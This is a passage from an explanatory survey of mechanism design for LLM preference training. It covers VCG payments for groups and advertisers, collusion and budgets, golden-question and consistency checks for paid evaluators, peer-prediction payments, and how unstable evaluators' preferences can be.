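Both shortcuts assume that the main training run finds the best model. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) points out that VCG payments no longer guarantee honesty if the provider uses a model that falls short of the best one. Suppose training moves the model only halfway from its starting point to the optimum. If Northside is honest, A's probability stops at 0.439 and Northside's utility is 0.653. If Northside claims to like B slightly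 more than A, with rewards of 0.93 for A and 1 for B, the training target lies past the true optimum. Training then stops at the true optimum of 0.378, and Northside's utility rises to 0.661. This particular lie improves the model, but the provider can no longer assume that reports are honest.

Later work on advertising has faced the same computational demands. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single optimisation to find the best outcome and calculate payments. *LLM-Auction* (2025) acknowledges that a company may have to relax strict incentive compatibility to get a payment rule it can calculate efficiently.

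### Experiments with LLaMA-2-7B

Sun and colleagues tested their mechanism on LLaMA-2-7B, an openly available language model from Meta. In the first task, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a humorous one. In the second, which used summaries of Reddit posts, one group cared about faithfulness and the other about overall quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

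They trained one model on each reward model, blended these models in different proportions using a technique called Rewarded Soups, and had the provider choose the best blend from this finite set. This avoided training a new model for each combination of reports. They tested only two kinds of misreport. A group could multiply its size by some factor or report rewards that exaggerated its differences with the other group.

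Both lies increased the group's value from the chosen model, but after Sun and colleagues subtracted the payments, no lie did better than honesty. Their additional tests had three groups, which wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In one test, the helpfulness group reported its true size of 4 and got a value of 1.05, or a utility of 0.43 after its payment. Doubling its reported size raised its value to 3.54 but lowered its utility to −1.83. Multiplying its size by 1.5 changed nothing, presumably because the provider still chose the same blend.

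Honesty did best, as the theorem predicts whenever a provider finds the best model in a fixed set, so this result mainly confirms the calculations. The more informative result is that such crude lies were enough to change the model. The groups were simulated, so the results don't show how real organisations would behave. If a provider made its blends from models trained on the groups' own reports, a lie could change the set of blends as well as the choice among them.

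### Advertisers who pay for each reply

Soumalias and colleagues designed their mechanism, MOSAIC, for companies that want a chatbot to mention them. In one example, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and a firm that offers music lessons and another that sells instruments would each like to appear in the reply. For each question, MOSAIC generates a list of candidate replies without retraining the model, obtains each advertiser's reward for every candidate, and picks one at random. A candidate is more likely to be picked if the advertisers value it highly and if the original model would have been likely to generate it.

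The payments leave an honest advertiser with an expected utility of

τ × log(sum over the candidates of exp(reward/τ) × probability of that candidate if the advertiser had not taken part)

where τ is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If A and B are the candidates and Northside is the advertiser, this is log(0.269 × e¹ + 0.731 × e^0.5), or 0.661, exactly as under the mechanism of Sun and colleagues. The advantage of MOSAIC is that it can calculate the best probabilities for a short list exactly. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy even when the list is too short to contain the best possible reply.

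This guarantee applies to a list of candidates that advertisers can't change through the rewards they report. MOSAIC works much better when the model that writes the candidates is given a description of each advertiser, so advertisers can still influence the list through these descriptions. Soumalias and colleagues assume that the descriptions are accurate and easy to verify.

They tested MOSAIC with a chat version of LLaMA-2-7B on 50 questions, each with 25 random seeds and two invented advertisers. With descriptions of the advertisers, four candidate replies gave better results than 20 did without them, and 20 came close to the estimated optimum. They estimated that this takes about as much computing as five ordinary replies. Without descriptions, the advertisers gained nothing from the mechanism at any practical number of candidates.

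MOSAIC can leave an advertiser with a loss, because a reply can harm a firm by favouring its rival, whether or not the firm takes part. Soumalias and colleagues show that no mechanism in their setting can rule out such losses while also guaranteeing honesty and approaching the best distribution of replies. MOSAIC does guarantee that an advertiser won't lose on average if it has no negative rewards for any candidate reply.

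### VCG payments from comparisons

The groups in Sun and colleagues' mechanism have to report a complete reward model, which few people could do directly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairwise comparisons instead. Its main example is an electricity grid operator that asks households to adjust their heating or cooling when power is short. Householders would struggle to put a dollar figure on being a bit too cold, but they can say which of two schedules they would prefer.

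The planner asks each household to make K comparisons, chosen to be as informative as possible, and fits its costs with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then picks the schedule with the lowest estimated total cost and pays each household the amount that its participation saves the others. If the other households would bear costs of $10 without it and $7 with it, it receives $3. With high probability, the most a household can gain by answering dishonestly is roughly proportional to

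d × √(log(1/δ) / K)

where d is again the number of features and δ the probability that the bound fails. As with the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The same error limits how much an honest household can lose by taking part.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, Landolt and colleagues compared VCG with a scheme that paid each household the costs its answers implied. By exaggerating its costs, a household could gain up to 0.22 under that scheme but no more than 0.03 under VCG. They did not use real preference data and leave that for future work.

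To turn comparisons into money, the planner must also know how sensitive each household's choices are to differences in value. Someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time might consider it $1 better, or might consider it $0.50 better and be twice as sensitive to the difference. Both cases produce the same comparisons, but the correct payments differ by a factor of two. Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows this sensitivity. A planner could estimate it by attaching known sums of money to the options and measuring how much they change people's choices, but it would have to make sure that people took the sums seriously.

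### Why the charges suit customers better than hired evaluators

Charging for influence makes sense for organisations that buy a model together. They know what they want to use it for, can compare its benefits with its price, and have already agreed to pay for it. It makes less sense for hired evaluators, because the developer pays them and many don't care how the model turns out.

If an evaluator doesn't care what the model outputs and honestly reports what it is worth to her, she assigns every output the same reward. VCG then gives her no influence and charges her nothing, and the developer learns nothing from her. Asking what the model is worth to her is the wrong question, because the developer usually wants her to report facts, apply its guidelines or give an opinion on the outputs.

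The charge can even discourage the most useful labels. Suppose Nadia is the only evaluator who notices that a popular answer recommends a dangerous dose of ibuprofen. Her label shifts the model away from the others' reported preferences, so she would pay more than anybody else. VCG treats their disagreement as a conflict of interest, although the others would agree with her if they knew what she knows.

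A developer could turn the charge into a wage by paying each evaluator a fixed sum minus her VCG payment. Payment equivalence allows this because the fixed sum doesn't depend on her report. But an evaluator who doesn't care about the model would earn the full sum by reporting that she likes all outputs equally, without reading any of them. Her wage would have to reward effort, which the VCG payment doesn't do. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* is closer to her situation, because its mechanism rewards workers for truthful feedback with influence or payment instead of charging them.

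Organisations that take part as participants still need evaluators. Northside must have a reward model to report, and would probably have to fit it to the judgements of its own staff. The VCG payment gives the hospital a reason to report this reward model honestly, but it gives the staff no reason to label carefully.

### Collusion and false identities

Under a strategyproof mechanism, no group can gain by lying alone, but two groups can still gain by lying together. Suppose a third hospital, Eastside, has the same preferences as Northside. If all three are honest, A's probability is 0.5, and Northside and Eastside each have a utility of 0.719 after paying 0.031. If both claim that B is worthless, A's probability rises to 0.731 and their utilities rise to 0.755 each. Each lie makes the other hospital's demands appear to harm the other participants less.

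A hospital can also do this alone by registering twice under different names. If Eastside is only Northside's second registration, A's probability is again 0.5. Northside pays 0.062 in total, about half of what it would pay for the same model if it reported double its size under one name. Its utility is 0.688, compared with 0.661 if it is honest.

Some results in auction theory are reassuring, but they mostly don't apply here. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) proves that bidders can't profit from false identities in a VCG auction if each bidder adds less to the total as more bidders join. The hospitals don't meet this condition, since Northside adds 0.661 to the total when Southside is the only other participant and 0.719 when Eastside also takes part. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion substantially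 reduces the performance of VCG only when coalitions are large, but with so few participants, even two hospitals may be a large coalition.

Changing the mechanism also has limits. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) concludes that an auction can't be immune to every possible coalition, and concentrates on preventing collusion by bidders who would lose if they were honest. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) describes a version of VCG that resists collusion, provided no participant can base a report on another's actual type. Hospitals in the same city might not meet this condition, because they could easily tell each other what they want.

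The most practical defence against false identities is to check who the customers are, which is feasible for hospitals but not for anonymous users. The provider can discourage collusion by keeping reports secret. If Northside lies as agreed but Eastside reports honestly, Eastside's utility is 0.781 instead of 0.755, so each has a reason to break the agreement when the other can't find out. Secrecy doesn't help if the two have a common owner or can inspect each other's reports.

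### Budgets

VCG assumes that participants can pay what they owe. Southside's payment in the original example is 0.122. If it had only 0.1 to spend, it would have to understate its preference for B, and the model would produce B about 60% of the time instead of 62%. Payments can be a much larger share of a group's value. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests with three groups, an honest group got a value of 2.66 from the model and paid 2.09.

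*Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (2020) shows that VCG auctions with budget limits are neither strategyproof nor fully efficient. Capping each person's value at their budget doesn't solve the problem. *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2014) gives an example in which two bidders each value an item at 2 and have a budget of 1. With both values capped at 1, the bidders tie, and at least one of them can't be sure of getting the whole item. That bidder can claim a budget of 1.5, win outright, and still pay only 1.

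*Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* (2011) reports that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a meaningful share of the best possible welfare in the worst case. It avoids this problem by assuming that the designer knows how values and budgets are distributed in the population. An advertising platform could estimate these distributions from millions of past auctions, but a provider with four hospitals as customers has very little data for doing so.

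### Buying influence

VCG adds up what people would pay, so those with more money can have more influence. Sun and colleagues' mechanism puts rewards on a common scale, but this doesn't prevent the problem because it assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group. Suppose Northside is rich enough that the model is worth twice as much to it in money. It then gets 1.350 after payment if it reports its rewards as (1, 0.5) and 1.380 if it reports (1, 0), so the payment no longer removes its reason to exaggerate.

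The scale at least limits how much influence Northside can buy. If the provider verifies the hospitals' sizes, the most extreme report Northside can make is (1, 0), so it can't raise A's probability above 0.5 at any price. A provider can also give more weight to staying close to the initial model, which reduces everyone's influence. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) lets ordinary content, such as a Wikipedia page, compete with the advertisements for a place in each part of a reply, so the reply need not contain any advertising.

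These safeguards protect non-participants only to the extent that the initial model already serves them well. The patients who will read the hospitals' answers submit no reward model and aren't counted in anyone's total. If Northside and Southside both prefer answers that discourage people from making appointments, the payments will give them an incentive to report that preference honestly, and the provider will train the model accordingly.

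## Paying for effort when no correct answer can be checked

Voting rules and charges for influence only matter to evaluators who care how the model turns out. Contractors who care only about pay and time need a reason to read the outputs. For most comparisons, the developer has no correct answer to check their labels against, so it has to tie their pay to another measure that improves when they read carefully.

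### What guessing earns

Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. The principal (the developer) offers a contract, and the agent (the evaluator) then decides how hard to work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues write the evaluator's utility as

G(pay) − E(η)

where η is again the share of comparisons she handles with care and E is the cost of that effort. G is the value of money to her. It flattens as pay rises, which makes her *risk-averse*: she would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $0 or $100. The developer gets the value of the labels minus her pay. Its contract must leave her at least as well off as her next-best job would, and η must be the level she would choose for herself under that contract. The benchmark is what the developer would gain if it could observe η and pay for it directly, which economists call the *first-best*.

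Paying a flat rate per label rewards guessing, and raising the rate doesn't help. If reading both outputs costs an annotator 20 cents' worth of effort, guessing leaves her 20 cents better off than reading, whether a label pays 50 cents or $1.

Paying only for labels that match the majority doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all careful evaluators prefer the longer output in half of the comparisons, and 60% of them prefer it in the other half. The majority then always prefers the longer output, so Nadia can collect every 50-cent bonus by clicking on it without reading. If she reads and answers honestly, she will disagree with the majority 20% of the time, earning an average of 40 cents per label for effort worth 20 cents.

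A bonus for matching one randomly chosen colleague has the same defect. If the colleague is honest, Nadia matches 76% of the time by being honest and 80% of the time by always choosing the longer output. Even when she has read both outputs and prefers the shorter one, her colleague will have chosen the longer one 60% of the time. If everyone always chooses the longer output, the labels will show a unanimous preference for length that the evaluators don't have.

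### Test questions with known answers

A developer can mix in *golden questions*, comparisons whose answers it already knows, without telling evaluators which ones they are. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test. The developer estimates an evaluator's commitment as the level that makes her answers to n golden questions most probable, and she passes if the estimate is high enough.

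They prove that under the best such contract,

variance of the test result ≈ constant / √(n log n)

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the formula gives its variance when the contract leads the evaluator to choose the first-best level of effort. She usually passes, so the variance is close to her chance of failing despite that effort. A risk-averse evaluator wants compensation for that chance, so the developer's shortfall from the first-best shrinks at the same rate. The formula doesn't measure how accurately the test estimates her effort.

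This rate is slow, since going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts the variance by a factor of only about 2.3. If her effort were fixed safely above the pass mark, her chance of failing would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, so a 1% chance with 100 questions would become roughly one in 100 million with 400.

The difference arises because evaluators adjust their effort to the test. Suppose there are 100 golden questions, the pass mark is 85, and the bonus is $10. Nadia is always right when she reads a comparison and right half the time when she guesses. If she reads 90% of the comparisons, she is almost certain to pass. If she reads only 80%, she still passes 96% of the time and loses just 40 cents in expected bonuses. Dropping to 70% would cut her chance of passing to 57% and cost her another $3.92, so she will probably stop at around 80%. A longer test lets her aim even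 closer to the pass mark, so the developer has to move the mark to get the effort it wants.

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for good golden questions:

- *The answer should be nearly certain.* If careful people split 50:50 on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show that an evaluator was careless.
- *The question should look like the others.* If evaluators can recognise the test, they can read the test questions and guess the rest.

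They find suitable questions by running a reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and picking those where its predicted preference is closest to 0% or 100%. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where its prediction was most certain. They suggest having experts check the selection and using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because evaluators may be able to identify and exploit the questions if there are too few.

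Liu and colleagues tested the criteria on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety people each judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. Participants who got both golden questions right received a bonus of half their base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like ordinary comparisons. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction, such as to select Response 1 to receive the bonus. The remaining seven comparisons had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them.

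| Golden questions | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless evaluators slightly better. With seven comparisons per person, the four-percentage-point advantage is less than a third of one answer each. Both groups were offered the same bonus, so the experiment tests how well the questions sort people, but not whether the bonus makes them work harder.

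Questions with certain answers also have a drawback, which is that they are much better at detecting people who don't read at all than people who skim. In one version of their model, a careless evaluator perceives a smaller gap between the outputs instead of choosing at random. If her commitment is half of what it should be, her accuracy on a comparison she would otherwise get right 90% of the time falls to 75%. The golden questions in the experiment had predicted preferences above 99.99%. Halving a gap that large still leaves her right 99% of the time, so the test would almost never catch her.

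A newer problem is that an evaluator can ask an AI model for the answer. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and careful reading raises this to 95%. To cover 20 cents of effort, the developer has to pay $4 per correct answer. If the model is right 99% of the time and reading raises this to 99.5%, the developer has to pay $40. Earlier researchers had found this problem in simple accuracy-based payments. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that it affects any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, and proposes an auditing scheme that keeps human effort at a chosen level for a finite cost, however accurate the AI becomes.

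### Checking evaluators against themselves

Golden questions need known answers, while the consistency check that Liu and colleagues propose only needs the evaluator to judge some comparisons twice. They compare it with the usual practice of having an expert label a sample of the same comparisons. In both cases,

probability of a match = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c is how informative the check is. A guesser always matches half the time. For an expert, c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful evaluator prefers the first output and q is the same probability for the expert. For repeated comparisons, c is 1 − δ, where δ (delta) measures how much careful judgements waver.

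The value of one check depends on its *Fisher information*, c² / (1 − c²η²), which measures how much the developer learns about effort from a single result. The table gives this figure for η = 0.9.

| Check | c | Match rate with full attention | Information per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated comparison, with δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 99% | 4.3 |
| Expert, when evaluator and expert each prefer the same output 90% of the time | 0.64 | 82% | 0.61 |
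| Expert, when each prefers it 60% of the time | 0.04 | 52% | 0.0016 |

When comparisons are close, a developer can hardly tell a careful evaluator from a guesser by having an expert check their labels. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest possible error for four preference datasets. In three of them, most comparisons were close, and a developer would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per evaluator to reach a reasonably reliable verdict. If an evaluator produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert might as well do the labelling, but the expert's labels would then need checking too.

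Repetition loses this advantage if even careful evaluators make a new choice each time, like the one who picked A 70% of the time in the earlier example. On a 60:40 comparison, c is then 0.04, the same as with the expert. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency in two preference datasets leans in particular directions, which random clicking would not explain.

An evaluator can also be consistent without reading the outputs. One who always clicks on the left-hand output gives matching answers unless the developer swaps the positions, and one who always picks the longer output gives matching answers even after a swap. The formula, however, assumes that careless evaluators guess at random.

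### A single bonus or pay that rises with quality

Once a developer has a check, it can offer a single bonus for reaching a pass mark or make pay proportional to the match rate. Suppose a day's effort costs Nadia $20 × η², she could earn $60 elsewhere, and the developer wants η to be 0.9. If she is indifferent to risk, the developer can pay her about $7 plus 73 cents for each percentage point of her match rate on repeated comparisons. With δ at 0.02, she can expect a match rate of 94.1% and average pay of $76.20, which covers the $60 she could earn elsewhere and the $16.20 cost of her effort. She would be worse off working either more carefully or less carefully than this.

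With an expert's labels on 60:40 comparisons, the same incentive requires paying $18 per percentage point of match rate. To keep the contractor's average pay at $76.20, the developer would have to charge her about $856 before she started. With 100 checks, luck typically moves the match rate by five points, which changes her pay by $90. Real contractors would refuse this contract. Someone indifferent to risk would accept it regardless of the number of checks, because she would care only about her average pay.

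For risk-averse evaluators, Liu and colleagues prove that the developer's shortfall from the first-best shrinks at these rates:

single bonus: 1 / √(I × n × log n)

proportional pay: 1 / (I × n)

where n is the number of checks and I the Fisher information of each. No contract of any form can do better than the order of 1/(I × n). The single bonus has the same slow rate as with golden questions, and for the same reason, since an evaluator works just hard enough to pass. If she could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, a single bonus would do far better. Earlier work by Mira Frick and colleagues found that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially.

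With a single bonus, a developer can predict that evaluators will settle roughly near the pass mark. Proportional pay gives less direct control over their effort, a limitation noted in the golden-questions paper. Liu and colleagues compare the two numerically, using assumed formulas for the value of money and the cost of effort. Nobody worked under either contract, so the rates can help a developer estimate how many checks are needed, but they don't predict how people will behave.

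### The bonus-penalty payment

Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed *peer prediction* in 2005 as a way to pay for honest answers by comparing them with other people's. The crudest form pays people whenever their answers agree. Better versions reward only agreement beyond what shared habits or popular answers would produce. Most of these assume that the questions are interchangeable before anyone answers them, but comparisons among the same few outputs are not, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

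Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this dependence into a payment. Write each answer as +1 if the evaluator prefers the first output of her pair and −1 if she prefers the second. Nadia compares A with B. One colleague, Pavel, compares a third output C with B, and another, Ruth, compares C with A. Then

Nadia's payment = (her answer × Pavel's answer) − (her answer × Ruth's answer)

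| Pavel prefers | Ruth prefers | Payment if Nadia reports A | Payment if Nadia reports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | +2 | −2 |
| C to B | C to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | C to A | −2 | +2 |

If Nadia prefers A to B, this is some evidence that A is good and B is bad. She should therefore expect C to beat B more often than it beats A, so she does better to report "A". If C is excellent, it will probably beat both, so its quality favors neither report.

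Suppose the outputs have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, with every assignment to A, B and C equally likely. Once Nadia finds that she prefers A, she should think there is a 58% chance that Pavel prefers C to B and a 42% chance that Ruth prefers C to A. On average, reporting A earns her 0.33, reporting B loses her 0.33, and guessing without reading earns nothing. If each unit is worth $1, reading and answering honestly earns her 33 cents, more than the 20 cents it costs her.

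The payment can be negative. The developer can add $2 to every payment so that nobody owes money, without affecting incentives. But it would then pay Nadia an average of $2.33 per comparison for work that costs her 20 cents. It could add less if it totalled the payments over a large batch.

The guarantee relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C more often than A beats B and more often than B beats C. The Bradley-Terry formula always satisfies this, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. Chen and colleagues also assume that no output looks better than another before anyone reads them, and that the probabilities don't depend on who makes the comparison.

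Under these conditions they prove that the payment is *symmetrically strongly truthful*, meaning that honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium in which all evaluators use the same strategy pays more. The equilibrium in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think pays the same. Reversing every answer leaves the payments unchanged, so no formula that uses only the answers can rule this out. The payment doesn't require evaluators to predict what others will say or the developer to know the distribution of scores. But the developer must collect the two matching comparisons for every pair, which can increase the total number of comparisons up to sixfold.

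The result depends only on Pavel's answer being more likely than Ruth's to match Nadia's, whatever Nadia prefers. Chen and colleagues call this condition *uniform dominance*, and prove that the bonus-penalty formula is essentially the only payment that makes honesty strictly best in every case where this condition holds. A developer can still rescale the formula or add an amount that doesn't depend on the evaluator's own answer.

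Chen and colleagues tested the payment on two existing datasets. From the first, they used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 women aged 30 to 49, who came from similar parts of Japan and had taken their time over the ranking. They chose this group partly so that its tastes would fit the assumptions. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other participants at random, calculated the payment, and averaged it over 100 draws. Over 75% of the women had a positive average payment with the real rankings, compared with about half when everyone's answers were replaced with random ones. A woman also tended to earn less when only her own answers were random.

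The second dataset recorded which artists 1,892 users of the music service Last.fm listened to and who their friends were. The payment rewards agreement with a friend and penalises agreement with someone who isn't a friend. When the question was whether a user listened to Lady Gaga, honest answers earned 0.37 on average, compared with about zero for random answers. With honest answers, over 76% of users had a positive payment.

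These tests show that the required patterns exist in some real preferences, but not that the payment changes behaviour, because nobody in either dataset received it or had a reason to lie. Random answers are also the easiest alternative for a peer-prediction scheme to beat.

### When all evaluators follow the same rule

In an *uninformative equilibrium*, all evaluators follow a rule that doesn't depend on what they think of the outputs. Under simple agreement pay, everyone can earn the full bonus without reading anything by always choosing the left-hand output. The bonus-penalty payment makes this unprofitable. If all three answers are +1, Nadia's payment is 1 − 1 = 0, and if everyone clicks at random, the average payment is also zero.

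The theorem covers rules that ignore the outputs, but not rules that depend on something easy to see, such as length. Suppose Nadia, Pavel and Ruth all choose the longer output, and every order of length is equally likely. Nadia earns 2 if C's length lies between the other two, which happens a third of the time, and 0 otherwise. She averages 0.67, twice what honest reading earned in the earlier example, and saves the effort of reading. She can't do better by deviating as long as the others keep to the rule. The payment rewards transitive answers, and choosing by length always produces them.

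In the model of Chen and colleagues, this can't happen because evaluators know only which output they prefer. In practice they can also see length, formatting and tone at a glance, and they don't need to agree on a rule beforehand if one is obvious enough. Golden questions in which the shorter output is clearly better would expose the rule of choosing the longer one, so a developer has good reason to combine them with peer prediction. Chen and colleagues also don't rule out better-paid equilibria in which evaluators use different strategies, though these would take more coordination.

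Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, address effort and honesty together, whereas Chen and colleagues leave out the cost of effort. They propose three properties that a mechanism should have:

- *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility*, which concerns equilibria where people answer without informing themselves.
- *ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, a version of the requirement that honesty be a best response to the honesty of others.
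- *Effort Competitiveness*, which concerns whether working hard pays as well as the alternatives.

Their summary names these properties but does not formally define them. It also introduces a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three. No later version containing the proofs appears to be public, so for now the mechanism is a research proposal that developers cannot rely on.

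### Evaluators who need to reach a threshold

Peer prediction usually makes honesty the best way for an evaluator to maximize her average score. This doesn't guarantee honesty if she is risk-averse or gets a bonus only above some threshold. *Peer truth serum*, an earlier scheme, shows why. It pays 1 divided by the answer's frequency when evaluators agree, so agreement on a rare answer pays more.

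In the example where careful evaluators choose the longer output 80% of the time, a match on "longer" pays 1.25 and a match on "shorter" pays 5. Suppose Nadia reads the outputs and prefers the shorter one. If she reports "shorter", she has a 40% chance of receiving 5, for an average of 2. If she reports "longer", she has a 60% chance of receiving 1.25, for an average of 0.75. When she prefers the longer one, she averages 1.06 by reporting "longer" and 0.75 by reporting "shorter". Overall, she averages 1.25 if she is honest and only 1 if she always gives the same answer. But if she needs a payment of 5 to get a bonus, she should always report "shorter", because that gives her a 20% chance of getting it, compared with 8% if she is honest.

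*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. If the other evaluators are honest, honesty must give an evaluator at least as high a chance of reaching every score threshold as any other strategy does. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score, however they feel about risk.

The simplest fix is to pay by lottery, with a higher score giving a better chance of winning a fixed prize. If Nadia's chance is her score divided by 5, she wins 25% of the time by being honest and 20% of the time by always giving the same answer. Because there is only one prize, only her chance of winning matters. But a lottery adds luck, so her pay depends less on how carefully she worked. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the questions into groups and holding a separate lottery for each.

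They also propose *enforced agreement*, which fixes in advance how many times each answer may count toward a score. Suppose Nadia judges 100 comparisons and the quota is 50 of each answer. If she reports "longer" 80 times, the mechanism randomly changes 30 of these to "shorter" before comparing her answers with a colleague's. If her colleague's honest answers stay unchanged, she matches 55% of them by answering honestly and 50% by always reporting "longer". She no longer gains by exaggerating how often she prefers the popular answer.

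With two possible answers, enforced agreement meets the stricter standard if signals are *self-predicting*, meaning that a colleague is more likely to give an answer when Nadia privately favours it than when she doesn't. This holds in the example, where colleagues choose the shorter output 40% of the time when she prefers it and 15% when she doesn't. Simple agreement pay requires signals to be *self-dominating*, meaning that a colleague's most likely answer is always the one she privately favours, which is false here. Zhang and colleagues find that in most settings with two answers, enforced agreement responds more strongly to effort, relative to the luck in the score, than the other schemes that meet their standard. Enforced agreement does assume that all the questions come from the same distribution.

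### Sincere minority tastes

In the sushi data, up to a quarter of people had an average payment of zero or less even though they had reported their real tastes. Peer prediction may therefore charge people for having unusual tastes, which is a more serious objection to it than laziness or collusion.

Suppose 80% of evaluators rank three outputs A, C, B from best to worst, while 20%, including Nadia, rank them B, C, A. Nadia compares A with B under the bonus-penalty payment. If she honestly reports that she prefers B, she loses 1.2 on average, and if she pretends to prefer A, she gains 1.2. Although she read carefully and has a real preference, the payment gives her a reason to hide it, and the developer would lose the labels that could have shown that people disagree.

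Chen and colleagues think their assumption that evaluators are similar is reasonable for the quality of language-model outputs, where people largely agree, but not for political opinions or other polarised subjects. The payment still worked reasonably well in additional tests with a less carefully selected group of sushi eaters, so it can tolerate some differences in taste.

Whether Nadia has a reason to lie depends on what she knows about her own type. If she doesn't know which of the two rankings is more common and thinks either could be the 80%, her own taste is evidence about everyone else's. She should then think it 80% likely that she is in the majority and expect honesty to earn her 0.72. Standard peer prediction similarly assumes that all evaluators start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen. But a member of a political minority usually knows that she is in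 one. Even if Nadia didn't know at first, she would still lose an average of 1.2 per comparison by answering honestly, and she would soon learn from her payslips that she is in the minority.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate AI models rather than to pay people. It calls the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and proves that honesty can remain the best policy without it if the pool of participants is large and diverse. This helps when people disagree about what others are likely to think. But if a person knows her tastes are unusual and her pay depends on colleagues who don't share them, the result doesn't give her a reason to report her tastes.

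Part of the objection doesn't apply when signals are self-predicting. Under peer truth serum, Nadia earned more by reporting honestly that she preferred the shorter output, even though most of her colleagues chose the longer one. An unpopular answer can be profitable as long as her preference for it makes it more likely that a colleague shares that preference. This protects an evaluator who is sometimes in the minority, but not one whose preferences differ from the majority's on every question.

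The developer could compare people in that position with evaluators who share their tastes, as the Last.fm test did with friends. It would have to know which evaluators are alike before it looked at the labels, because otherwise evaluators could choose their group by how they answered. The consistency check avoids this problem because it compares each evaluator only with herself. Nadia passes it whatever her taste is, provided it is the same the next time she sees the pair.

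## Evidence that evaluators' answers depend on how they are asked

The consistency check, voting rules, VCG payments and peer prediction all assume that an evaluator has a settled preference before anyone asks for it. Researchers have tested this assumption by repeating questions, rewording them, and changing what evaluators believe about the system they are training. Answers are fairly stable for some kinds of question and much less stable for others.

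### Four explanations for a split vote

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about an operation. Output A recommends it and output B advises against it. Of 100 evaluators, 70 choose A. At least four different situations could produce this split:

- *Random error.* Everyone leans towards A, but the outputs are close and people waver or misread, so each evaluator chooses A 70% of the time.
- *Differing tastes.* Seventy evaluators always prefer A and 30 always prefer B.
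- *Dependence on the question.* Everyone prefers A if the prompt mentions a 90% survival rate, and B if it mentions a 10% death rate. Seventy evaluators saw the survival rate.
- *No attitude.* Forty evaluators prefer A. The other 60 have no view and click at random, so about half of them choose A.

The developer could tell these situations apart by asking the same people again.

| Explanation | Same answer to the same wording | Same answer to the other wording | Pattern over ten repeats |
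|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 58% | 58% | Each evaluator chooses A about seven times |
| Differing tastes | 100% | 100% | 70 always choose A, 30 always choose B |
| Dependence on the question | 100% | 0% | Answers change only with the wording |
| No attitude | 70% | 70% | 40 always choose A, the rest about half the time |

Real data will contain a mixture, and few evaluators would tolerate ten repeats. Repeating pairs of varying difficulty is a more practical way to separate random error from missing attitudes. Evaluators who have a preference but make mistakes will answer more consistently as the difference between the outputs grows, while those with no attitude will remain erratic even when the outputs clearly differ, and many of them will choose "no opinion" if the interface offers it. Answers may also depend on which other outputs are on the screen, which the developer can test by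 repeating a pair with a third output added or removed.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing evaluators at least 20 other items before repeating one, and repeating it in a separate session where possible, so that evaluators can't answer from memory. They also point out that no such test can detect when evaluators interpret a word differently. If one evaluator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. The developer would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

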